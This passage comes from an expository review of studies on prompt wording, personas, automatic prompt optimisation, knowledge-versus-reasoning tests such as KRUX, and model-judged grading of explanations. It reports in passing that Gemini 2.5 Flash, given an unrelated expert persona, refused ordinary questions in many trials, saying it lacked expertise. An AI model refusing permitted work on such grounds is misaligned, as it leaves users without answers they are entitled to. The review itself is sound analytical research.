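| "I order you to answer" | 22% | 33% | 49% |

The choice of passing standard affects the results more than any of the prompt wordings. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o passes 47% of the questions if it only has to answer correctly more than half the time, and 30% if it has to be right every time. Meincke and colleagues point out that 30% is not significantly better than guessing, which they put at 25%. That comparison only works for a guesser who gives the same answer to a question every time, since someone who guessed afresh each time would practically never be right 100 times in a row.

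Removing the answer format lowered the score by about 9 points under the strictest standard but hardly at all under the majority standard. The format therefore seems to have made GPT-4o more consistent without making it right on more questions. Perhaps, without the format, the model wrote out some working that varied from run to run.

GPT-4o's scores with "please" and "I order you" differed by at most 4 points under any standard, and none of these differences was significant. GPT-4o-mini scored about 6 points higher with "please" under the majority standard. This was the only significant difference in six comparisons, and the difference for GPT-4o was in the opposite direction.

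On some individual questions, accuracy differed widely between the same two prompts. GPT-4o was 61 percentage points more accurate with "please" on one question and 63 points less accurate on another. With 100 trials per prompt, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 25 points on any of the 198 questions, so these gaps come from the wording. However, they probably exaggerate how much the wording affects the model's accuracy.

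The reason is that Meincke and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero, so the software always takes the most likely token. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 51% and option B 49%. At temperature zero it will answer A almost every time. If adding "please" moves two points of probability from A to B, it will answer B almost every time, a swing of nearly 100 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because doing so can turn small differences between questions into large ones.

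GPT-4o was therefore probably nearly undecided on the questions with big swings, and some other change of wording might have changed its answers just as easily. Comparing two equally neutral wordings question by question would show whether politeness itself had any effect. Either way, if adding "please" changes the answer to a physics question, an explanation that mentions only physics is incomplete.

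### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

Nine months later, the same Wharton group tested personas in *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). They compared twelve conditions on six models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. One condition had no persona. Eight told the model it was a world-class expert in a field, from physics to history, and three told it that it was a layperson, a young child or "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese". The questions came from GPQA Diamond, plus 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models answered each question 25 times.

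On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model, even when its field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model, but it may be luck. Fifty comparisons between equally good prompts would produce at least one p-value that low about 22% of the time. A study of this size could also easily miss a real benefit of 2 or 3 points from an expert persona, since the confidence interval for the young child gain extends nearly 7 points either side of the estimate.

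The results on MMLU-Pro were similar for five of the six models. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with all five expert personas that Basil and colleagues report for it. The engineering expert raised its score by 8.9 points, or about 27 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. Expertise is an unlikely explanation, because for most of these experts, most of the questions were outside their field. Something else that the expert prompts share, such as their emphasis on deep knowledge, may have helped this model.

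Low-knowledge personas reduced accuracy more consistently. All three made o4-mini less accurate on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona did the same to GPT-4o. A model playing a toddler still knows chemistry, so its lower score reflects the role more than its knowledge. The role also makes its explanations hard to interpret, because a childish mistake it reports may have led to the wrong answer or may be part of the act.

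When given the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. If a grader counts those refusals as errors, the persona will seem to have damaged the model's reasoning in trials where it didn't attempt an answer.

Personas may affect how an answer sounds more than how good it is. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares quality ratings for answers given with and without an expert role. The role made almost no difference on questions that asked for advice (4.39 against 4.38) and lowered the rating on conceptual questions from 4.44 to 4.33. It often added terminology and hedging, which made the answers seem more expert but also made them harder to read. A persona can therefore make an explanation more plausible to some readers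 without making the answer more accurate.

### Prompts that software writes

Automatic prompt optimisation searches for a good prompt instead of relying on hand-written advice. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used method, Genetic-Pareto. It starts by trying a simple prompt on a small batch of training questions. A language model then reads the replies, scores and any grader comments, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the software tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and the software returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

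In the earlier question about gas in a steel cylinder, for example, the critic might find that the model keeps using Celsius and add an instruction to convert temperatures to kelvin first. Always rewriting the current best prompt tends to stop producing improvements, so GEPA draws on every prompt that does best on at least one validation question, after discarding any that another prompt matches on every question and beats on at least one. Instructions from a prompt that works well for gas problems but poorly for genetics can therefore still carry over to new prompts.

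An automatically optimised prompt needs to be tested on questions that were not used to find it. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which used 64 legal questions, optimisation raised GPT-5's score from 44 to 47 when the software had no access to the test questions, and to 61 when it did. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of checking clinical notes, reports gains of 5 to 7 points on the 20 consultations used to select a prompt, but these gains disappeared on 47 new consultations.

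Agrawal and colleagues used separate test questions, and GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tasks rose from 53.0% to 65.2%. None of the tasks was a science exam. The largest gain, 31 points, was on questions that require searching several documents. One of the starting prompts for those questions barely described the task, so much of that gain may have come from explaining it properly.

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a simplified version of GEPA to optimise prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2. They did this on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and on algebra problems that require proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They then gave the prompts to three other models. They concluded that the optimised prompts helped DeepSeek most and did not transfer reliably, because each model has its own "local" logic.

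They do not state how many questions they used, but the scores give it away. All 32 percentages in their results are multiples of 1/36: 91.67% is 33/36, 88.89% is 32/36, and so on. The full set of 198 questions could not have produced 91.67%, which would be 181.5 correct answers. With 72 questions, about half of the scores should have been odd multiples of 1/72, and none are. Each test therefore almost certainly had 36 questions, or fewer questions asked more than once. In those terms, the GPQA results are:

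| Model | Simple prompt | "Chain-of-thought" prompt | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 33 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Each model's best and worst prompts differ by at most two questions. Optimisation gained DeepSeek two questions, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM 5 one each, and Claude none. These differences are far below the minimum of six, so the GPQA results are not evidence that the optimised prompt worked or that it failed to transfer. Pandey and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of test questions, so DeepSeek's small gain may include questions the optimiser had already seen.

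The algebra results vary more but do not fit the conclusion either. With optimisation, GPT-5.4-mini solved four more problems, while DeepSeek, the model the prompt was meant for, solved only three more. Only Claude's results show a difference that might pass the test. Claude solved 11 of 36 problems with the simple prompt and 18 or 19 with each of the other three, two of which did not come from the optimisation. The improvement probably came from the detailed advice on writing Lean that all three contain. The label "chain of thought" is also misleading here, since that prompt told the model to think step by step but to output only code.

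Larger studies give a better idea of how well prompts transfer between models, though none of them used science questions. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised on the small model Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) also reports smaller gains on other models, with a few losses. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

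Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested six prompt optimisers on eight models with 559 chess puzzles. Four of the models improved significantly. When the researchers gave the best prompts to other models, scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model came from a method that gained 7.6 points on average there, but it lowered the scores of five of the other seven models. Studies like this one provide the evidence for Pandey and colleagues' claim, which may well be right, that prompts often suit one model better than another.

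### Experiments on behaviour

A two-word change can flip a model's answer, and a prompt that helps one model can harm another. Holtzman and Tan (2025) nevertheless argue, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, that prompting can teach researchers something about how models reason. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording scores best on one model and task, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim. They compare prompt science to the study of animal behaviour, and see work on a model's internal activity as its complement, much as neuroscience complements psychology.

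Their best example involves shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Researchers found that models could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. A general procedure for shifting letters would work equally well for any number. The experiment therefore revealed something about how the models did the task without requiring researchers to examine their internals.

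Holtzman and Tan accept that prompts are brittle, but they regard this as useful information about what a model responds to. They answer the worry that findings will not carry over to other models by arguing that testing several models is a good way to separate general capabilities from quirks. Expert personas have not done well by that standard, but step-by-step prompting has, since it improved calculation across many models.

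Optimised prompts are harder to defend as evidence about reasoning, because an optimiser keeps whatever raises the score, whether that is a better strategy, a missing fact, a clearer answer format or luck. Agrawal and colleagues ran their optimiser in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The drop had little to do with reasoning, since most of the replies ended with a placeholder copied literally from the format instructions instead of an answer.

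Pandey and colleagues treat their optimised prompts as evidence of how the model reasons, and the prompts do read that way. The final algebra prompt, for example, includes an instruction to test small values before attempting a proof. But that doesn't show that the model follows the instruction, or that the instruction helped. To find out, a researcher could delete it, rerun the prompt on several hundred new problems, and check both the scores and whether the model still tests small values. Such a test would be prompt science in Holtzman and Tan's sense, rather than prompt engineering.

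Holtzman and Tan also think that researchers put too much weight on faithful explanations. They say the only truly faithful explanation would be the complete computation, which would be useless to a reader. But an explanation can be faithful about coarser facts, such as whether the word "please" changed the answer to a chemistry question. A user can check that by removing the word, asking the question another hundred times, and comparing the results with the reasons the model gave.

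## Supplying the facts to separate knowledge from reasoning

When a model misses a science question, the score doesn't show whether it failed to bring up the right fact or had the fact and used it badly. Li and colleagues tried to tell these apart by writing the relevant facts into the prompt. A model that then succeeds probably lacked the facts or could not recall them, while one that still fails probably has trouble with the reasoning.

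*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places tasks on a continuum from recall to reasoning, according to how much a model has to transform a fact to answer the question. The potassium chlorate problem, for instance, lies closer to the reasoning end. Where a question falls also depends on the solver. Li and colleagues give an example that mainly tests recall, which asks which of four molecules has C3h symmetry (a particular combination of rotation and reflection). A chemist who had not memorised the answer would have to work it out from the molecules' shapes.

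### SciReas and SciReas-Pro

Li and colleagues first needed questions that require both knowledge and reasoning. They started with 111 subtasks from ten existing benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and LabBench (a set of laboratory biology tasks). They read 20 questions from each subtask and dropped the subtask if any of them could be answered without outside knowledge or in a single step. They also excluded niche subjects and capped the size of some subtasks to save money. The resulting suite, SciReas, has 75 subtasks and 15,567 questions in subjects from physics to medicine and engineering.

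Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long the trace may become. Li and colleagues ran six models on SciReas at low and high effort:

| Model | Gain from high effort (points) | Cost relative to low effort |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6.8 | 7.9 times |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 5.8 times |
| GPT-5 | 3.0 | 4.3 times |
| o3 | 2.2 | 3.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.9 | 4.1 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.4 | 11.7 times |

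Results differed widely between the benchmarks in these averages. High effort raised o3-mini's score from 46.0% to 66.3% on SciBench, a set of college-level calculation problems, but did not improve its score on SciEval, which was already 84%. Across the suite, questions containing a number gained more than those without one, which fits the earlier finding that chains of thought mainly help with symbolic work.

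SciReas-Pro is a harder subset of 1,260 questions, which Li and colleagues describe as those that o3-mini or o4-mini missed at low effort and solved at high effort. They argue that a model has the same knowledge at both settings, so a question it solves only with high effort must require complex reasoning. On this subset, GPT-5's gain from high effort grew from 3.0 points to 12.2, and Gemini's from 0.4 to 2.3.

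These larger gaps are partly a result of how the questions were selected. Suppose o3-mini has a 50% chance of solving a question at either setting. One time in four, it will miss the question at low effort and solve it at high effort, and the question will enter SciReas-Pro by luck. GPT-5 wasn't used in the selection, so this kind of luck can't explain its gap. But if extra effort helped two OpenAI models on a question, it is likely to help a third. The 12.2-point gap therefore comes from questions chosen to show the effect, and 3.0 points is the better guide to how much effort matters on scientific questions in general.

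The published selection rule also doesn't match the numbers. SciBench has 692 questions, so o3-mini's 20.3-point rise means it newly solved at least 140 of them, yet SciReas-Pro contains only 40 SciBench questions. Perhaps a question had to meet the condition for both models, not just one.

A more basic difficulty is that extra effort may not improve only the reasoning, since Ma and Hewitt found that a reasoning trace can also help a model recall facts. Li and colleagues examined a sample of low-effort failures and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning, and GPT-4.1, which they used as a judge, gave a similar figure. But it is hard to tell from a failed answer whether the model lacked a fact or did not reason far enough to need it.

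### The KRUX procedure

Li and colleagues designed KRUX (Knowledge and Reasoning Utilization Exams) to test recall more directly. It has four steps:

1. A source model, such as DeepSeek-R1, answers a question, and the researchers save its reasoning trace.
2. DeepSeek-R1, now working as an extractor, rewrites each fact in the trace as a general sentence that leaves out the details of the question.
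3. The researchers put the list of facts before the same question and give both to the model they want to test.
4. They repeat this with the facts in five random orders, then compare the average score with the score for facts from another source.

In slides for a 2026 conference, Li and colleagues give the example of a question about why an AC motor on a variable-frequency supply also needs a variable voltage. The answer is to avoid saturation. One extracted fact relates the motor's speed to the supply frequency and the number of poles, and another states that induction motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. Neither fact mentions saturation, so the tested model still has to connect them to it.

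### Training on mathematics and on science

Li and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also made three reasoning versions of each by training it on traces written by DeepSeek-R1. One version learned from traces on competition mathematics, another from traces on scientific and technical questions from the website StackExchange, and a third from both. The mathematical traces teach long reasoning without adding scientific facts, so the version trained only on mathematics shows the effect of reasoning practice alone.

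Qwen's score on SciReas rose from 37.1% to 40.5% after training on the science traces, to 42.0% after training on the mathematical ones and to 42.8% after training on both. The mathematical traces may have helped more than the science ones because much of the suite involves calculation. In SciReas-Pro, 1,172 of the 1,260 questions contain a number. Of the other 88, the original Qwen solved 11, the mathematics version 12, the science version 21 and the combined version 25. Llama's mathematics version solved no more of the 88 than the original Llama did. The sample is small, but it suggests that on the hardest questions mathematical training helped mainly with calculation.

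### What the supplied facts changed

The next table shows KRUX results on the full GPQA set and a selection from MMLU-Pro. "Own facts" come from the tested model's trace, and "R1's facts" come from DeepSeek-R1's.

| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen, science traces | 41.6% | 52.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |
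| Qwen, mathematical traces | 39.5% | 53.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen, both | 40.8% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama, science traces | 39.0% | 53.2% | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| Llama, mathematical traces | 36.2% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama, both | 39.4% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 72.7% |

On GPQA and LabBench, the ordinary models given R1's facts beat all of their reasoning versions that did not have those facts. Li and colleagues report a relative advantage of 10% or more, which is about 4 to 6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, ordinary Qwen led by only 2 points, and ordinary Llama finished 3 points behind its combined version. The comparison favours the ordinary models because R1 is a far larger model and had already worked through the same question, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound.

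The reasoning versions also gained from R1's facts, by 11 to 18 points on GPQA and 5 to 9 on MMLU-Pro. If a trace helped only by recalling facts, the ordinary and reasoning versions should score the same when given the same facts. But on GPQA, Llama's combined version led the original by 11.2 points with R1's facts, compared with 10.4 when each used its own facts. On MMLU-Pro, its lead shrank from 16.1 points to 12.2. Reasoning training must therefore do something that R1's facts do not replace. Part of that could still be recall, since a reasoning version can produce further facts in its own trace.

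Li and colleagues asked whether the mathematics versions had learned new facts or had become better at recalling facts they already knew. They turned the facts in these versions' traces into multiple-choice questions. On the questions from GPQA traces, ordinary Qwen scored 72.3% and its mathematics version 73.0%, so the training had added little knowledge. But when ordinary Qwen received the mathematics version's facts instead of its own, its score rose from 34.2% to 36.9% on GPQA and from 59.0% to 63.7% on MMLU-Pro. Llama's score rose from 47.7% to 53.9% on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model recall relevant facts that it already knew.

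That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the facts that the ordinary model knew. Qwen got more than a quarter of the quiz on GPQA facts wrong, and supplying those missed facts may have produced some of the gain. A cleaner experiment would supply only the facts that Qwen got right on the quiz. The gain on GPQA is also small, about 12 of the 448 questions.

On GPQA, Qwen's mathematics version scored 5.2 points higher than the original, and giving the original that version's list of facts raised its score by 2.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, the lists produced 59% of the corresponding gain for Qwen and 52% for Llama. Recalling facts therefore seems to account for roughly half of the improvement in these small models, or less if the lists contain more than facts.

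### Other tests of recall

*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) addresses the question with 144 pairs of science problems that need the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the first problem uses the ideal gas law to find a pressure, and the second uses a formula for weak acids to find a pH. Better reasoning should help with both problems, whereas better recall might help with only one. In five comparisons of reasoning models or modes with ordinary ones, reasoning helped on 69 pairs, and on 63 of these it helped with only one problem.

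Chance would produce almost the same pattern. Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems and lost 20 with its reasoning mode on, which is consistent with random variation. If 21 gains were spread at random among the 288 problems, the expected number of pairs in which both members gained would be less than one, so nearly every gain would appear to depend on knowledge. The prompt also told the models to think step by step in both modes, so they were not answering directly even in the ordinary mode.

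Better evidence comes from general trivia questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) extracted facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces and removed any that restated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's answer. Giving the model the remaining facts helped considerably more than giving it meaningless text of similar length, even with the reasoning mode off. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it received a list of the earlier kings.

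Meaningless text also helped. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the trace with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one trivia set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model seems to use the extra tokens for computation whatever they contain. A reasoning trace can therefore improve recall without containing useful facts. This probably doesn't explain the KRUX gains, because adding Qwen's or Llama's own facts to the prompt hardly changed their scores. Gekhman and colleagues also found that reasoning improved recall most in weaker models, so results from Qwen and Llama may overstate its importance in stronger ones.

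### Whether the facts give away the answer

A list of relevant facts can also contain part of the solution, because choosing which facts matter is part of solving a problem. One GPQA question is about a therapy in which a molecule called a Morpholino makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures, including R-loops, is not involved. R1's list includes a statement that R-loops are not directly involved in the relevant kind of splicing. The list from Qwen's own trace includes a more direct statement that using a Morpholino in this way does not involve R-loops. Both statements nearly answer the question, though neither names an option letter.

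Li and colleagues checked the facts from 100 traces by hand and found none that revealed the final answer. They also gave the small models their own facts back and found no significant change in score. This second test is good evidence that the extractor did not add useful knowledge, but it cannot detect a leaked answer. If Qwen's facts reveal the option it chose, Qwen will choose that option again and its score will stay the same. The researchers did not run this test on R1 with its own facts, and it would have had the same weakness.

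A better test would use questions that R1 got wrong. If its facts pulled Qwen towards the same wrong option, the list would be revealing R1's conclusion. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, ran a similar test on 100 medical calculation questions, giving whole traces to other models after removing explicit statements of the answer. Agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of it was on the same wrong answer. Deleting the stated answer is clearly not enough to prevent leaks, though KRUX probably leaks less because it removes more of the solution.

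Facts can help even when they don't come from a solution. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) reports relative gains of 33.4% on MMLU-Pro and 36.2% on GPQA's physics questions from searching a large general collection of text for relevant passages. A passage may happen to contain the answer, but no model chose it by first solving the question. Missing knowledge is therefore an obstacle, though KRUX can't measure exactly how large it is.

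### Useful traces and faithful traces

KRUX measures whether a trace contains something that helps another model. R1 might pick an option immediately because it had memorized a similar question, then write a trace full of true and relevant facts. Those facts would help Qwen just as much as if R1 had used them to choose its answer, so Qwen's higher score could not show whether R1's trace was faithful.

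Useful traces may also be more convincing. Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate four kinds of trace, and the kinds that produced more agreement between models tended to get higher ratings. Four kinds are too few to establish a general pattern, but if the pattern holds, readers will tend to trust traces that are useful to other models, whether or not those traces are faithful.

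A reasoning trace may help a model answer correctly without explaining the answer, as in one example from Gekhman and colleagues. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The trace only restated the question and planned a web search, which the model could not run. The model also gave the right year when the trace was replaced with "Let me think" repeated to the same length.

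## Grading the explanation as well as the answer

When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right year for Pennington's induction, nothing in its trace supported the answer. Researchers measure how often this happens by grading the explanation separately from the answer, usually with another model as the judge. They test whether the explanation is valid, meaning that its facts are true and its steps support the answer.

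### What guessing adds to a score

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions, knows the answers to 60 and guesses the other 40. About 10 of its guesses will be right, so it will score about 70. About one in seven of its right answers is then a guess, however good the explanation reads.

More generally, if a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, and gets a proportion *s* of the questions right, then

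proportion known = (4s − 1) / 3

share of right answers that are lucky = (1 − s) / 3s

Lucky guesses make up a third of the correct answers from a model that scores 50%, but under 2% of those from a model that scores 95%. Guessing therefore distorts the scores of the older and smaller models in these studies much more than those of the best current ones.

For real models, questions do not fall so neatly into known and unknown. If the model can rule out two options on each of the 40 questions and guesses between the other two, it will get about 20 right and score about 80, and a quarter of its right answers will be guesses. It may also do worse than chance on questions with a tempting wrong option.

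### Requiring a justification

In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* (2025), Zhang and Nguyen of Amazon Web Services gave credit for a right answer only if its explanation was acceptable. They tested 21 Claude, Mistral and Llama models on the 448 questions of GPQA's main set and on 500 exam-style questions about Amazon's cloud services. A judge model compared each explanation with the official one and passed or failed it. The abstract describes a justification for every option, but the GPQA instructions require only a correct derivation for a calculation. A conceptual answer must also explain why key wrong statements are wrong, if the official solution does so.

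Scores fell by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 points on the cloud questions. The last column of this table applies the guessing formula to some of the GPQA results:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and accepted explanation | Proportion known, by the guessing formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.9% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.9% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
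| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 22.5% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4% | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| Mistral Small | 27.5% | 13.4% | 3.3% |

For 15 of the 21 models, the stricter score is within 3 points of what the formula predicts, so guessing alone could account for most of the drop on GPQA. However, a judge that rejected some good explanations and accepted some explanations of lucky guesses could also produce the same totals. Mistral Small scored higher than the formula predicts, perhaps because it could answer some questions and chose tempting wrong options on others, or because the judge accepted explanations of guesses.

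Llama 3.3 70B did much worse than predicted, partly because of how it wrote its explanations. The prompt limited the reasoning to four or five sentences, leaving little room for a long derivation. When Zhang and Nguyen added five worked examples with explanations, the model's stricter score rose from 22.5% to 29.9%, while its ordinary score rose by less than a point. On the cloud questions, its ordinary score was 70.4% and its stricter score was 25.0%, and guessing would explain only about 10 points of that 45-point gap.

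Zhang and Nguyen ran the judge three times on each explanation and took the majority verdict, which tests only the judge's consistency. They report no comparison with human graders. The GPQA judge was Claude Sonnet 4, and the four models with the smallest drops were all Claude Sonnet models, including the judge itself. This may reflect bias towards related models, but these four were also the most accurate, so they had the fewest lucky answers for the judge to reject.

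One failed explanation concerns methyl 2-oxocyclohexane-1-carboxylate, a six-membered carbon ring carrying a ketone and a methyl ester. The question asks how many oxygen atoms the main product contains after heating with sodium hydroxide, acidifying and heating again. The base splits the ester, acidifying forms a carboxylic acid group, and heating again removes that group as carbon dioxide. The product is cyclohexanone, C₆H₁₀O, which has one oxygen atom. The model instead named methyl cyclopentanone, which has the wrong ring and an extra methyl group, but it chose the right option because that molecule also has one oxygen atom.

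### Separate grades for answer and reasoning

Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, graded answers and reasoning separately to study a way of saving memory. As a model writes, it stores internal numbers for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. This store gets very large in long traces, and many compression methods shrink it by discarding the numbers for most tokens. Ai and colleagues let an uncompressed model write a full trace, compressed the stored numbers for that trace, and had the model continue to its final answer. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then labelled the answer right or wrong and the reasoning fully correct or not.

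Even without compression, Qwen3-8B answered 57.7% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but the judge found faulty reasoning behind 42% of those correct answers. In a separate run in the same paper, with almost identical accuracy, the judge found faulty reasoning behind only 24%. The difference is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the judge probably saw different text or applied its standard differently. The guessing formula predicts 24% for a model with this score. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, it predicts 19%, which matches the judge's result.

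The same small model gave faulty reasoning for far fewer of its right answers on tests where guessing is harder. The share was 4% on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, and 6% on medical calculations. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to account for much of the problem on GPQA Diamond.

Compression raised the share of faulty reasoning without necessarily lowering the score. With one method, LagKV, Qwen3-8B still answered 57.9% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose to 90%, from 42% without compression. Enough of the original trace had survived to recover the answer, but not the argument for it. The judge's "faulty" label also covers missing reasoning, so some of these replies gave only an answer. A method that stored every token less precisely raised the share less, to 55%.

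A strict label of this kind counts an error in a side remark the same as a gap in the main argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the model either abandoned the line of thought containing the error or corrected it. In seven, the error was in a supplementary claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. If other sets of traces are similar, figures like 42% greatly overstate how often the main argument fails.

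### Checking single steps

Ordinary software can check some of the steps in chemistry problems. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemCoTBench-V2, a set of 5,620 chemistry problems in 18 tasks. Models fill in a template of intermediate results, such as the number of rings in a molecule or the site of a reaction. Fixed rules then check, for example, whether the atoms and charges balance and whether the entries agree with one another. If a problem has a definite answer, the software also compares each step with a reference solution.

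One task asks whether two SMILES strings (text codes for molecular structures) describe the same molecule. Eight models averaged 86.9% correct answers, but all the steps matched the reference in only 29.9% of replies. Valid alternative routes to the answer do not explain this gap, because only about 30% of replies passed the rules that need no reference. Other tasks gave quite different results. When asked to delete part of a molecule, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 98.7% of the time and matched the reference at every step 96.7% of the time.

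When models ranked reaction conditions, their replies passed the general rules 99.4% of the time but matched the reference only 11.6% of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a match shows only agreement with their benchmark, which does not cover every possible chemical argument.

Benchmarks also differ in how they combine the grades for single steps. ChemCoTBench-V2 mostly requires every step to pass, so a model that gets each of five independent steps right 80% of the time will pass about 33% of problems (0.8⁵). *Multi-Physics* (2025), a set of Chinese physics problems, instead has Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each step right or wrong and averages the marks. A ten-step derivation with one fatal error scores 90% under averaging and zero if every step must pass. Averaging also lets a model raise its score by padding, since ten trivial true statements can outweigh the one step that matters.

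A well-structured explanation can still rest on a false premise, so its facts need checking too. *TRACE* (2026) scores how well an explanation moves from evidence to claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a GPQA question on electrochemistry scored highly, with clear steps and a double check. But the model wrongly assumed that the abundant protons in an acidic solution speed up the reduction of oxygen, and sound reasoning from that premise led to a wrong answer.

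### Extracting the argument from a paper

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind SciReas) tests whether models can analyse arguments that scientists have already made. It uses the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* papers, half in biology and half in the physical sciences. For each paper, the models receive the introduction and a list of points from it and from the abstracts of the papers it cites. They must then build a tree of inferences leading to the paper's core idea, adding any premises the scientists left unstated.

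The model must label every step as one of three kinds of inference, which the team takes from the philosopher Charles S. Peirce. The gas cylinder can illustrate them:

- Deduction applies a general rule to a case. Gas at constant volume gains pressure when heated, and this cylinder was heated, so its pressure rose.
- Induction draws a general pattern from cases. Pressure rose with temperature in every cylinder tested, so it probably does so in all of them.
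- Abduction proposes an explanation for an observation. The gauge reads lower than it should, and leaks lower the pressure, so the cylinder may be leaking.

The benchmark has two scores. Reasoning edge accuracy is the proportion of steps that are valid, judged by a vote of three models. Entity coverage is the proportion of the paper's core concepts, typically eight to ten, that appear in the valid steps. Steps with an improper combination of labels automatically count as invalid. The table's last column excludes these steps and gives the range across the three kinds of inference.

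| Model | Valid steps | Core concepts covered | Valid among properly labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 41.4% | 54.1% | 56–73% |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% | 40–57% |
| Grok 3 | 33.1% | 53.8% | 74–87% |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking mode | 24.2% | 69.7% | 42–59% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% | 57–63% |

None of the ten models did well on both scores. Claude Opus 4 covered the most concepts, but fewer than a quarter of its steps were valid. Gemini in thinking mode had the highest accuracy and covered about half of the concepts. Longer trees did not help much. Grok 4 wrote an average of 20 steps per paper and o3 wrote 12, but only about five of each model's steps were valid.

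The table only partly supports *ARCHE*'s conclusion that the models lack a genuine grasp of reasoning. GPT-4o's properly labelled steps were valid about 60% of the time, so its overall score of 15.8% implies that it labelled only about a quarter of its steps properly. Most of its failures, and more than half of Grok 3's, therefore seem to be labelling errors. Such errors don't necessarily show poor reasoning, since a scientist who had never read Peirce might also make good inferences and label them badly.

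### How far to trust a model judge

Agreement figures for judges are easy to misread. Suppose a human grader passes 90% of explanations and a judge passes all of them. They agree 90% of the time, although the judge has not detected a single bad explanation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This judge would have a kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. *ARCHE* reports that its panel of judges was right on over 88% of the steps that humans had labelled. That figure can't be converted to a kappa without the share of valid steps in the sample. All three judges were also among the models the benchmark tested.

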